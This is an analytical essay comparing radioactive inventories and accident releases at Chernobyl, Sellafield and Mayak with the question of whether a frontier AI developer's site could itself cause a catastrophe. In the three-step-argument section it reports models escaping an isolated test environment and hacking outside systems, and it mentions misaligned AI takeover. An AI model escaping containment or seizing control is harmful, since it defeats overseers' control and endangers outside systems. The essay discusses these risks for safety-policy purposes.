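# Stored hazard and single-site catastrophe: nuclear facilities compared with frontier AI developers

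## The question and the argument behind it

A nuclear reactor that has run for some time holds a large stock of radioactive material, and a single accident can spread part of it over other countries. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, contaminated land across much of Europe. The most capable AI models also come from a small number of large data centres, where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "frontier developers") build them on specialised chips. Some leaders of the AI industry have compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. But an AI model is a file, which gives off no radiation or heat and does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer.

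This makes it plausible that a disaster could not start at an AI developer's premises the way it can at a reactor, because all the harm would come later, from what people or machines did with the file. This view affects when safety measures have to begin. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what counts as a stored hazard.

### Hazard, risk and inventory

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same word. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water on the floor of a room. A barrier that keeps people out leaves the slipping hazard in place but makes the risk very small. In the example in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the same ocean is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a large liner. The paper expresses the relation as a rough equation, risk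 = hazard / safeguards, and concludes that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as people like but never zero.

Their exact definition starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each possible accident gives a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. A hazard is the same set without the probabilities, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. They refused to reduce risk to probability times damage, because that would equate a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. Under these definitions, a site can have a very large hazard but a small risk, which is how *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) can describe nuclear energy as largely "safe" and "high-hazard" in the same sentence.

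Judgments of risk also depend on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake that other people had put there. Without knowing about it, he would have denied that reaching in was risky. A developer that has not yet tested a new model may be in roughly the same position.

European law on chemical plants defines hazard in more physical terms. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a hazard as "the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation" with a potential to damage health or the environment. A site that holds more than a listed amount of a substance falls into a lower tier of regulation, and one that holds more than a second, larger amount falls into an upper tier. The directive uses the word "inventory" for the stock, so a site's hazard inventory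 is the quantity of harmful material it holds. For radioactive material, the unit is the becquerel, which is one decay per second.

The two definitions give different answers for a file of weights. The file is not a dangerous substance, and calling it a dangerous physical situation would stretch the term. But it belongs on Kaplan and Garrick's list as soon as anyone can describe a route from the file to serious damage, however many human decisions lie along that route. The directive also complicates the idea of a "stock". Dangerous substances count as present at a site, even when its tanks contain none, if one can reasonably foresee that a process there would generate them once it ran out of control. What a site holds for legal purposes therefore depends partly on what its processes could produce when they go wrong. Training an AI model is also a process, so the same question can be asked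 about it.

### What a developer does with a model

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Computers start with random numbers, use them to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and adjust them after each error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software reinforces whatever led to success. Some of these tasks take place in software environments where the model can write and run code or operate a web browser. The final numbers, called weights, make up the trained model.

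An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out actions as well as produce text. A program gives the model a goal, the model outputs a command, and the program carries out the command and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. For example, the company's engineers may set agents to write software, run experiments or test other models. Publication, if it happens, comes later, when the developer makes the model or its weights available to others.

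A model in storage is an inert file, but it is running, and often acting, during the later stages of training and during internal deployment, before any outside customer has used it.

### The argument in three steps

The argument that AI sites do not pose reactor-like danger tends to appear in fragments, which can be reconstructed as a single argument as follows.

1. One site can cause a catastrophe in other countries only if it holds a large stored hazard that one accident can release.
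2. A frontier AI site holds no such hazard, because a model harms nobody until someone or something acts.
3. So one AI site cannot by itself cause such a catastrophe.

"One accident" here means one event at one site, even if it involves a chain of broken parts and human mistakes. "Catastrophe" means very large harm that reaches beyond one country.

The nearest published statement of step 2 is probably in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all", and that trained models are software which people can copy without limit. It opposes basing AI governance on the export controls and inspections developed for nuclear weapons, but does not go on to step 3. The broader view that AI is a normal technology, whose effects depend on how people choose to use it,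 also lends support to step 2.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Step 1 fails if even one catastrophe could start from a site with only a small stock. The obvious candidate is an infectious virus, which multiplies after it escapes, so the amount in the laboratory is a poor guide to the eventual harm.

Step 2 is harder to interpret. It joins two claims with "because", but the second does not obviously support the first. Kaplan and Garrick call the ocean a hazard even though it drowns nobody who stays well inland. A defender can fairly reply that the ocean is the wrong comparison, because sailors choose to go to sea, whereas people do not choose to have radioactive dust fall on them. But this reply changes what step 2 has to mean. The further act must now be a choice that comes between the model and the victims, and that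 someone could realistically decline to make.

The words "or something" cause more trouble. If they include the model itself, running as an agent, then the act that step 2 requires can happen inside the developer's building with no outsider involved, and requiring an act provides no protection. If they exclude the model, step 2 becomes the factual claim that agents do no serious harm unless a person decides that they should. Evidence can count against that claim, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into outside systems.

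The conclusion is only that one accident at one developer could not do great damage by itself. It leaves open whether AI is safe, and whether millions of users with a powerful model could together do great damage.

### When safeguards would have to start

If the argument holds, the natural place for the main safeguards is the point of publication, and several proposals put them there. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may be sold. AI products would reach the market in stages, after audits and risk assessments. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, wants a similar body. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, he told *The Guardian* that developers should have to show that a model's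 benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, would have companies assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, an idea borrowed from the rules for research on lethal pathogens. Their proposal is a little more cautious because it requires security during testing as well.

If the argument fails, a check at publication comes too late for anything that happens during training or while the developer's own staff use the model. The developer would need to isolate its computers, monitor what agents do and have a reliable way of stopping them throughout both stages.

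Even if the argument were sound, it would not quite justify delaying safeguards. A thief can copy weights that the developer never meant to publish, so protection against theft has to come early anyway. An accident during training could also do harm worth preventing, even if it did not cause a catastrophe in several countries. The argument would remove only the reason for early safeguards that applies to reactors, which is that the site alone could be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

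### What published comparisons compare

There is a fair amount of writing that sets AI beside nuclear technology, and most of it is about bombs and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, from physicists' attempts at secrecy in the 1930s to the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy
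- strategy between rival powers, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons
- safety regulation within one country

Only the last group deals much with nuclear power as an industry that has accidents. Hatz calls this group relatively new and names about seven works in it. They study the nuclear regulator's powers, thresholds for acceptable risk, the law on who pays after an accident and systems for reporting mishaps. Some recommend oversight throughout development, testing and deployment, which would make sense if the three-step argument were wrong. As Hatz describes them, none of the works starts from the contents of a reactor core.

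Seven out of 43 may understate the interest in reactors. The search terms Hatz lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about reactor safety, so her search would have found the weapons literature more easily. Still, critics of the analogy focus on weapons, as its supporters do. Klyman and Piliero compare the centrifuges that enrich uranium with the chips that train models, and point out that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, which AI lacks. Afina and Lewis observe that plutonium and enriched uranium leave traces that inspectors can measure, while software does not. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no scarce ingredient that a group of states could withhold. These arguments concern the materials for building a weapon and how to stop them spreading, and have little bearing on what accumulates inside a power station or how it gets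 out.

A handful of works compare AI with reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explicitly sets aside the arms race and pairs reactor meltdowns with "misaligned AI takeover", in which a system with aims its makers did not intend seizes control. Its purpose is to work out who should be liable for losses too large for ordinary compensation, and for that the size of the loss matters more than its mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a method from nuclear regulators, some of whom require operators to estimate the probability of severe accidents and keep it below a set limit. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) applies nuclear risk-management strategies to systems built on large language models.

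*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) comes closest to the physics. It describes early reactors as having inherent weaknesses that engineers controlled with added safety devices. In its account, Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail, and designers turned to reactors that were safe by construction. The paper argues that developers should likewise build good values into a model from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. This argument is about design, which affects how easily a dangerous stock gets out, and it leaves open whether a model contains such a stock at all. But it would put the most important safeguard inside the training run, where, according to the three-step argument, there is no urgency.

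In public debate the word "Chernobyl" usually refers to the size of a shock. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, fears that one large AI disaster could stall the American industry through a loss of public confidence. As a precedent, its paper *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) cites an analysis that associates the 1979 partial meltdown of an American reactor at Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Hinton expects a Chernobyl-like event, such as an AI-enabled attack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system, and he was explicit that he was comparing scale.

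## How much radioactivity a reactor or waste tank holds, and how far it can reach

The shock at Chernobyl was so large because of the radioactive material that had built up in the reactor's core. Physicists can estimate the amount fairly well from the reactor's heat output and how long it has run. The same calculation explains why some of the material stops accumulating within weeks while some keeps accumulating for as long as the fuel stays in the core.

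### How the stock builds up

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. The dangerous material forms while the reactor runs. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the split releases heat and leaves two smaller atoms, called fission products. Most fission products are unstable and emit radiation when they decay. Each kind has its own half-life, the time it takes for half of any quantity to decay.

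Iodine-131 and caesium-137 are the fission products that matter most to people living downwind of an accident. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and collects in the thyroid. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and resembles potassium chemically, so plants and animals take it up easily.

The stock of either one depends on how fast the reactor makes it and how fast it decays. Suppose the reactor splits F atoms a second, and a fraction y of those fissions (the "yield") leads to the substance in question. Then Fy new atoms appear every second. Meanwhile, a fixed fraction λ of the atoms already present decays every second, where λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. If N is the number of atoms present, then

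dN/dt = Fy − λN

If the core starts with none of the substance, the solution is N = (Fy/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Activity in becquerels is the number of decays per second, or λN, which gives

activity = F × y × (1 − e^(−λt))

At first, the bracket is close to zero and grows in proportion to time. After several half-lives it is close to 1, and the activity levels off at Fy because atoms decay as fast as the reactor makes them.

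F can be calculated from the reactor's heat output. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. At full power, a Chernobyl-type reactor produces 3,200 megawatts of heat, or 3.2 × 10⁹ joules a second, about a third of which becomes electricity. F is therefore about 10²⁰ fissions a second.

About 2.9 percent of uranium-235 fissions lead to iodine-131, so its activity levels off at 2,900 petabecquerels (PBq; 1 PBq is 10¹⁵ becquerels). It reaches half that level in eight days and more than 90 percent in four weeks. A reactor that has run for ten years therefore holds almost the same amount of iodine-131 as one that has run for three months.

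For caesium-137 the yield is about 6.2 percent, so the ceiling is 6,200 PBq, but a core would have to run for about a century to reach 90 percent of it. After two years, λt is 0.046 and 1 − e^(−λt) is about 0.045, which gives 280 PBq. After four years the figure would be almost 550 PBq. Caesium does not build up indefinitely in real cores, because operators remove spent fuel, and the caesium in it goes wherever they store the fuel.

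The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates that the Chernobyl core held 3,200 PBq of iodine-131 and 280 PBq of caesium-137 on 26 April 1986, when the reactor had been running for a little over two years. The formula's caesium estimate is closer than expected for such a simple method, since no reactor runs at full power every day and the Chernobyl operators replaced fuel during operation. Its iodine estimate is about 10 percent too low, probably because some of the energy came from plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel during operation and yields more iodine-131 than uranium when it splits. For strontium-90, which also has a half-life of about 30 years, the formula gives roughly 280 PBq and the agency gives 200, partly because plutonium yields less strontium than uranium. The formula is therefore suitable only for approximate estimates.

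The weights involved are small. About 87 kilograms of caesium-137 has an activity of 280 PBq, while about 700 grams of iodine-131 has 3,200 PBq. Caesium-137 decays more slowly, so it takes many more atoms to produce the same number of decays per second. Becquerels are therefore more useful than kilograms for a hazard inventory.

Once the chain reaction stops, F falls to zero and only decay remains. The iodine's activity drops to a thousandth of its starting level in 80 days, while the caesium's drops by a little over 2 percent a year.

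### What escaped from Chernobyl

The inventory is the radioactive material that could in principle escape. Engineers call the amount, form and timing of what actually escapes the "source term", and the share of the inventory that escapes the "release fraction". The Nuclear Energy Agency's estimates show that the release fraction at Chernobyl differed greatly between elements.

| Substance | Half-life | In the core (PBq) | Release fraction | Escaped (PBq) |
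|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 5.3 days | 6,500 | 100% | 6,500 |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | 3,200 | 50–60% | about 1,760 |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 280 | 20–40% | about 85 |
| Strontium-90 | 28 years | 200 | 4–6% | about 10 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,400 years | 0.85 | 3.5% | 0.03 |

Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so all of it escaped. Iodine and caesium evaporate at the temperatures of a burning core. The fuel does not evaporate easily. About 3.5 percent of it, roughly six tonnes, escaped as fragments that contained plutonium.

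The release lasted about ten days. On the first day, 704 PBq of iodine-131 escaped. The daily amount fell to 62 PBq by 1 May, rose to 130 PBq on 4 and 5 May while the molten core was very hot, and then dropped sharply. The release lasted long enough for the wind to change direction, which is one reason so many countries received some of the material.

The figure of 85 PBq for caesium took years to establish. In August 1986 Soviet scientists estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the volatile elements had escaped, but they had counted only what fell on Soviet territory. In 1988 a United Nations committee added measurements from the rest of the world and estimated 70 PBq, of which 31 PBq had fallen in the Soviet Union and the rest, more than half, outside it. Later researchers analysed the debris inside the ruined building. They found that about 47 percent of the caesium had left the fuel and that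 some of this had stayed in the building, which gave a release of 85 ± 26 PBq. The 1988 estimate falls within that range. 85 PBq of caesium-137 weighs only about 26 kilograms.

### Where it came down

The large fuel fragments fell within about 100 kilometres. Most of the iodine and caesium travelled on particles less than a micrometre across, which can stay in the air for days and come down mainly with rain, so the contamination was very patchy. The ground within 30 kilometres of the reactor generally received more than 1,500 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre (kBq/m²). Some villages about 200 kilometres away, where it rained on 28 and 29 April, received up to 5,000 kBq/m².

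The first alarm outside the Soviet Union came from a Swedish nuclear power station, where monitoring detected contamination on workers. People there initially suspected a Swedish reactor. The wind was then blowing towards Scandinavia and later carried the plume south over central Europe and the Balkans. Where it rained as the plume passed, as in parts of Austria, Switzerland, southern Germany and Scandinavia, the ground received more than 37 kBq/m², and a small area near Gävle in Sweden received more than 185 kBq/m². The average was 59 kBq/m² in the province of Upper Austria, about 3,000 times the average of 0.02 kBq/m² in Portugal. Instruments detected the plume as far away as Japan and North America, though countries outside Europe received very little, and monitoring networks in the southern hemisphere did not detect it.

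Chernobyl's harm to other countries lasted a long time. *Consequences in Norway after a hypothetical accident at Sellafield* (Thørring, Ytre-Eide and Liland, 2010) includes figures on how the actual Chernobyl fallout affected Norwegian farming. About 2.3 PBq of caesium-137 fell on Norway. Sheep, goats and reindeer graze on natural pasture, where the soil is rich in organic matter and has little of the clay that binds caesium, so plants can keep absorbing it for decades. In lambs from the Valdres district, contamination took about 11 years to halve. In reindeer slaughtered in autumn, it halved every four or five years until 1995, then declined no faster than the caesium itself decays. Norway had to adopt countermeasures, such as giving sheep Prussian blue, a pigment that binds caesium in the gut.

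Chernobyl is direct evidence that an accident at a single site can do lasting damage in other countries, although most of the worst contamination was in the Soviet Union.

### Tanks that hold the products of many cores

A reactor core holds only a few years' worth of caesium because operators regularly remove spent fuel. Reprocessing plants collect the caesium from many cores in one place. They dissolve the spent fuel in nitric acid and extract the uranium and plutonium for reuse, leaving a highly radioactive liquid that contains most of the fission products. By then the iodine-131 has decayed, but most of the caesium-137 and strontium-90 remains. The plants concentrate this liquid and store it in tanks, which need constant cooling because the liquid produces heat.

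The best-documented example in Europe is at Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England. Norway lies downwind in common weather, and its environment ministry asked the country's radiation protection authority to find out what an accident there could do. Ytre-Eide, Standring and colleagues (2009), in *Consequences in Norway of a hypothetical accident at Sellafield*, started with the inventory. A building called B215 held about 1,000 cubic metres of the liquid in 21 tanks. British figures for April 2007 gave 6,280 terabecquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre (a terabecquerel, TBq, is a thousandth of a petabecquerel), and the team multiplied this by 1.5 because it understood that the concentration might rise in future:

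1,000 m³ × 6,280 TBq/m³ × 1.5 ≈ 9,400 PBq

The inventory of about 9,400 PBq is about 34 times the caesium in the Chernobyl core. A release of 1 percent would be 94 PBq, slightly more than the 85 PBq that escaped from Chernobyl.

More recent figures are much lower. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Waste Stream 2D02 High Level Liquid Waste* (2023), a datasheet from the public body that owns Sellafield, lists 1,060.5 cubic metres at 2,070 TBq per cubic metre on 1 April 2022. The total is about 2,200 PBq, roughly a quarter of the Norwegian figure and eight times the Chernobyl core. At that level, an accident would have to release about 4 percent of the liquid to match the Chernobyl release. Fifteen years of decay would have reduced the 2007 concentration only to about 4,400 TBq per cubic metre, so the rest of the drop must come from changes in the liquid or from revised estimates.

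The factor of 1.5 is also a bit doubtful. The 2022 datasheet gives the same factor for its caesium figure, but as a margin of error, so the true concentration could be higher or lower by that factor. If the 2007 factor meant the same, the Norwegian team used the top of a range as a forecast. That matters little in a worst-case study, but it would make 9,400 PBq a poor estimate of what the tanks ever held.

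The stock sits in separate tanks, so the size of a release also depends on how many tanks an accident involves. Under the 2009 assumptions, an average tank held about 450 PBq of caesium-137, and releasing a fifth of that to the air would have equalled the Chernobyl release. If the 2022 stock were spread evenly over the same 21 tanks, each would hold a little over 100 PBq, and a single tank would have to release about four-fifths of its caesium-137 to match Chernobyl.

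The stock is shrinking because Sellafield is turning the liquid into solid glass, which is much harder to disperse. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield* inventory for 2025 forecasts that the work will finish by 2037, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield* (2026), a report on a July inspection, gives 2036 as the target. The work may take longer, since the 2022 datasheet states that its forecasts made no allowance for the glass plant performing below expectations.

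### The modelled accident at Sellafield

The Norwegian team assumed that an explosion and fire had put between 0.1 and 10 percent of the caesium into the air, without trying to work out how the accident would happen, and calculated where the wind would carry it. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute ran the calculation with its computer model for nuclear emergencies. The model represents the release as a large number of particles that drift with the air. Particles near the ground mix evenly through the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is a few hundred to 2,500 metres deep. Each particle loses part of its radioactive load to fallout and decay as it travels.

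The simulation used weather observed in October 2008, when a low-pressure system south-east of Iceland was driving south-westerly winds and rain across the North Sea. In the simulation, fallout started to reach Norway nine hours after the release. With a 1 percent release, the west coast received between 100 and 500 kBq/m² of caesium-137 within 48 hours, and a large area of southern and central Norway received more than 10 kBq/m². After Chernobyl, the most contaminated mountain areas received about 100 kBq/m² and the west coast about 5 kBq/m². Fallout in the model is proportional to the release, so a 10 percent release gives ten times as much and a 0.1 percent release a tenth.

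The team also repeated the 10 percent case with particles 8.6 micrometres in radius instead of 2.2, to test whether the result depended on very fine particles. Somewhat less caesium reached Norway, but the west coast still received more than 100 kBq/m².

Thørring and colleagues then estimated how the 1 percent case would affect food. In that scenario, about 17 PBq fell on Norway, seven times as much as after Chernobyl. In the first years, up to 80 percent of Norwegian lambs could have exceeded the legal limit for meat, and 30 to 40 percent would probably have stayed above it for many years. Farmers would have had to treat or specially feed several hundred thousand animals a year, in some areas perhaps for decades. Reindeer herding would have suffered badly in the first year because the fallout came in late October, just before the winter slaughter. Crops would mostly have escaped direct contamination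 because the harvest was already in. The two studies support a claim of severe and lasting damage to farming, but they provide little evidence about human health because they did not estimate illness or deaths.

The weakest part of these results is the assumed release. Neither study gives a probability for it or names a sequence of faults that would cause it, partly because the relevant safety information was not public. According to a British parliamentary office that the Norwegian team cited, earlier assessments had assumed releases ranging from 0.01 percent of one tank's contents to more than 10 percent of the contents of all the tanks. If the tanks hold equal amounts, the top of that range is about 20,000 times the bottom, so precision in the results calculated from the release is of limited use.

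Another limitation is that the team used only one weather pattern, from October 2008. The meteorologists regarded it as fairly typical of the season, but that month was wet, and Bergen, on the west coast, received 182 percent of its normal precipitation. Rain brings caesium down, so a drier day would probably have left less of it on that coast, and a different wind would have carried it elsewhere. The model also covers only caesium-137. A real release would have included strontium-90 and other products, which would have made the consequences worse.

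In the model, fallout is proportional to the amount released, so the estimate can be scaled to the lower 2022 stock. One percent of that stock is about 22 PBq, and the same weather would put about 4 PBq of it on Norway, still more than the 2.3 PBq that arrived from Chernobyl. This assumes that an accident could send 1 percent of the liquid into the air.

### Harm abroad and detection abroad

The one very large accident of this kind happened in 1957 at Mayak, a Soviet reprocessing site in the southern Urals, when a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling failed. Ytre-Eide and colleagues estimate that the tank held about 740 PBq. About 90 percent of this fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the other 74 PBq away, leaving a trail of contamination about 300 kilometres long. The consequences for people living there were serious, but the trail lay entirely inside the Soviet Union.

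Mayak's 74 PBq release can't be compared directly with Chernobyl's 85 PBq, because the Mayak figure covers a mixture of radioactive substances and the Chernobyl figure covers only caesium-137. The release fraction is more useful. The Mayak tank lost a tenth of its contents to the wind. If an average Sellafield tank had lost the same fraction of its caesium in 2022, it would have released about 10 PBq. In the Norwegian weather scenario, about 2 PBq of that would have reached Norway, close to the amount that reached it from Chernobyl. This is only a rough guide, because the British tanks have different contents, construction and safety systems (Ytre-Eide et al.).

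A trail like Mayak's could reach Ireland from Sellafield if the wind blew towards the west, since Dublin is only a little over 200 kilometres away. Norway is about 750 kilometres from Sellafield, more than twice the length of the Mayak trail.

Sixty years after the explosion, Mayak was the suspected source of a release that did reach other countries. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year. Researchers estimated the release at about 250 TBq, while a commission convened by a Russian institute put it at about 100 TBq. No country has admitted responsibility. To look for the source, Hopp, Zok and colleagues measured ruthenium's stable isotopes, which occur in nature in nearly constant proportions, in air filters from Vienna (*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017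 atmospheric release*, 2020). Filters from before and after the episode had the natural proportions, but in the filter from the week of the cloud the ratios differed by tens of percent. Those ratios matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and ruthenium from the spent fuel of a Russian type of power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel of that type, and wind models also pointed to the southern Urals.

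Russian officials denied that Mayak was involved. One Russian scientist argued that the soil nearby would have contained hundreds of thousands of times the normal amount if Mayak had been the source. Hopp and colleagues still considered Mayak the most likely source, and the fuel signature and the wind together are fairly strong evidence for this.

The size of the release matters more than its exact source in determining how far it can reach. The release of 250 TBq (0.25 PBq) was about 300 times smaller than the release of ruthenium-106 from Chernobyl. Instruments across a continent could still measure it, at concentrations between 0.8 microbecquerels and 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. Someone breathing air at the highest concentration would take in about 3 becquerels a day.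 Using standard dose factors, this would add at most a few percent to the radiation people receive from natural sources. A release can therefore be detected in twenty countries without causing meaningful harm in any of them.

Hopp and colleagues believe this was probably the largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing so far. The Mayak explosion of 1957 was far larger, but its known contamination stayed within one country. Researchers have modelled serious harm in another country from a waste tank, but nobody has observed it. The modelled spread of caesium is reasonably credible, because caesium from Chernobyl travelled that far and contaminated the same pastures. It is much less certain that a tank at Sellafield could release enough caesium into the air.

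### The inventory as an upper limit

In all of these cases, the release equals the inventory multiplied by the fraction released, which cannot exceed 1. The Chernobyl core contained 280 PBq of caesium-137, so an accident there could have released at most about 3.3 times as much caesium-137 as the real one did.

A reactor running out of control could produce more radioactive material during the accident. European law on chemical plants allows for this kind of production when it counts what a site holds, but in a reactor it would add very little to the stock of long-lived products. At full power, the core in the worked example adds about 0.4 PBq of caesium-137 a day. A surge to a hundred times normal power for ten seconds would add about 0.005 PBq, as much as 17 minutes of ordinary running. A waste tank normally has no chain reaction, so its stock can only decay until somebody adds to it.

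Caesium does not multiply after it escapes. Whatever falls in one place can't also fall in another, so the amount released limits the area it can contaminate. If the 85 PBq released at Chernobyl had fallen evenly at 37 kBq/m², it would have covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, and the core's entire caesium inventory would have covered about 7.6 million. The area actually contaminated to that level was far smaller because the fallout was so uneven. This limit rules out a continent-wide disaster from a small stock of caesium, and anyone with the reactor's operating records or a sample from the tank can calculate it before an accident. It does not predict how bad an accident will be, because the damage also depends on where the rain falls and who lives there.

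## How one accident lets the material out

Most accidents release far less material than the site holds. Caesium from a tank in one country can reach pastures in another only if something supplies the energy to drive it out and it turns into vapour or particles light enough for the wind to carry. The tank, the building and the filters that normally hold it in also have to fail in the same accident.

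### The five factors

Engineers can put numbers on these conditions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994), a handbook for safety analysts, calculates the source term by multiplying five factors:

source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leakpath factor

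- The material at risk is the amount that the accident could act on. A spill might involve one tank, while an earthquake could involve everything in the building.
- The damage ratio is the share of this material that the accident actually affects. If an explosion reaches 400 grams out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.4.
- The airborne release fraction is the share of the affected material that ends up suspended in the air. Drops that splash out and land nearby do not count.
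- The respirable fraction is the share of the airborne material in particles small enough for people to inhale, usually those up to 10 micrometres across.
- The leakpath factor is the share of the airborne material that gets through the building and its filters to the outside. If there are several barriers in a row, the analyst multiplies their factors together.

The material at risk is a quantity in becquerels or grams, and the other four factors are fractions between 0 and 1. The respirable fraction matters for people who breathe the air near a site. Including it can understate fallout on farmland, because particles too large to inhale also contaminate grass, so an analyst estimating contamination in lambs would leave it out.

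The airborne release fraction depends heavily on the form of the material and on what happens to it. The handbook takes its values from experiments, many of them small, in which researchers heated, spilled or blasted samples and collected what stayed in the air. It recommends a cautious upper value for each kind of accident:

| What happens | Airborne release fraction (upper value) |
|---|---|
| A gas escapes from its container | 1 |
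| A water-based liquid boils | 0.002 |
| A liquid sprays out under pressure from a hole below its surface | 0.0001 |
| A water-based liquid heats up without bubbling | 0.00003 |

Take an average tank at Sellafield, which would have held about 105 PBq of caesium-137 in 2022 if the stock was spread evenly. Suppose that its cooling fails and all of the liquid boils. The damage ratio is 1, the airborne release fraction is 0.002, and the handbook cautiously sets the respirable fraction for boiling at 1. If the building and its filters let through 1 percent of what reaches them, then

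105 PBq × 1 × 0.002 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0021 PBq

With the filters working, the release is about a 40,000th of the caesium that escaped from Chernobyl. The filters reduce the release as much as removing 99 percent of the tank's contents would. If the filters failed completely, the leakpath factor would be 1 and the release would be 0.21 PBq, still only a 400th of Chernobyl's.

In the middle case of the Norwegian study of Sellafield, 1 percent of the caesium from all the tanks entered the air. By the same calculation, the handbook's upper value would give a release of 0.2 percent, even if every tank boiled and no filter worked. A release of 1 percent therefore needs something more violent than boiling.

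The example above holds only while there is still liquid in the tank. More violent accidents are possible, and the handbook leaves out some that are peculiar to tanks of high-level waste, including the behaviour of the salts that remain when the liquid dries. It also gives 1 as the only definite upper limit for an airborne release fraction, since an analyst can always imagine a bad enough combination of conditions.

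### Heat that nobody can switch off

A fire or explosion at an ordinary factory usually gets its energy from fuel or chemicals, which the operator can keep away from the dangerous material. Radioactive material supplies some of the energy itself, because each decay releases a little heat, and a large stock releases enough to boil water.

In a reactor, this decay heat begins as a small part of normal output and continues after operators stop the chain reaction. A standard approximation for it is

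P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's heat output at full power, P is its output after shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds it ran beforehand. The second term corrects for the limited running time, because the long-lived products build up slowly.

Because of the power of −0.2, the heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The first term halves only when t becomes 32 times as large. The heat follows this pattern because the fuel contains hundreds of substances with half-lives from fractions of a second to many years. The short-lived ones produce most of the heat in the first minutes and then decay away, leaving the longer-lived ones.

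For a reactor of Chernobyl's size, 3,200 megawatts, that has run for a year, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 86 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 34 |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 15 |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 4 |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 0.9 |

These figures are approximate, but the scale is right. Over the first day, the fuel gives off about as much heat as the reactor produces in nine minutes at full power. That is enough to boil away nearly 700 tonnes of cold water, so someone has to keep supplying water or remove the heat another way. If they can't, the water around the fuel boils off, the fuel heats up, and its metal casing starts to react with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. Eventually the fuel melts, and the iodine and caesium in it evaporate.

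Waste tanks heat up much more slowly. Britain defines high-level waste partly as waste that may become significantly hotter because of its own radioactivity, which designers have to allow for, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *How much radioactive waste is there in the UK*. The Authority's datasheet shows that each cubic metre of Sellafield's liquid contained 1,510 TBq of strontium-90 in 2022, as well as its caesium-137. At standard decay energies, those two substances and their short-lived products give off about 540 watts per cubic metre, so an average tank would produce about 27 kilowatts, roughly as much as nine electric kettles.

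If such a tank lost all cooling at 50 °C and no heat escaped through its walls, the liquid would take four or five days to reach boiling point and more than a month to dry out. In practice some heat would escape, so both would take longer. Operators would have days or weeks to restore cooling, whereas reactor operators may have only hours. But caesium and strontium decay so slowly that they would still be producing heat after a month.

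### The tank that dried out at Mayak

The 1957 explosion at Mayak began with this kind of heating. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, an essay on the explosion's technical and organisational causes, includes two accounts of it. One is from a 2017 scientific paper by Akleyev and colleagues, who used Soviet records, and the other is from James Mahaffey's book *Atomic Accidents*.

Mayak made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons and stored the liquid waste in metal tanks inside concrete vaults. A full tank held 70 to 80 tonnes, mostly nitrate compounds. Water carried away the decay heat, and instruments measured the temperature and the level of the liquid. The waste also contained acetates from the chemical process, according to Mahaffey.

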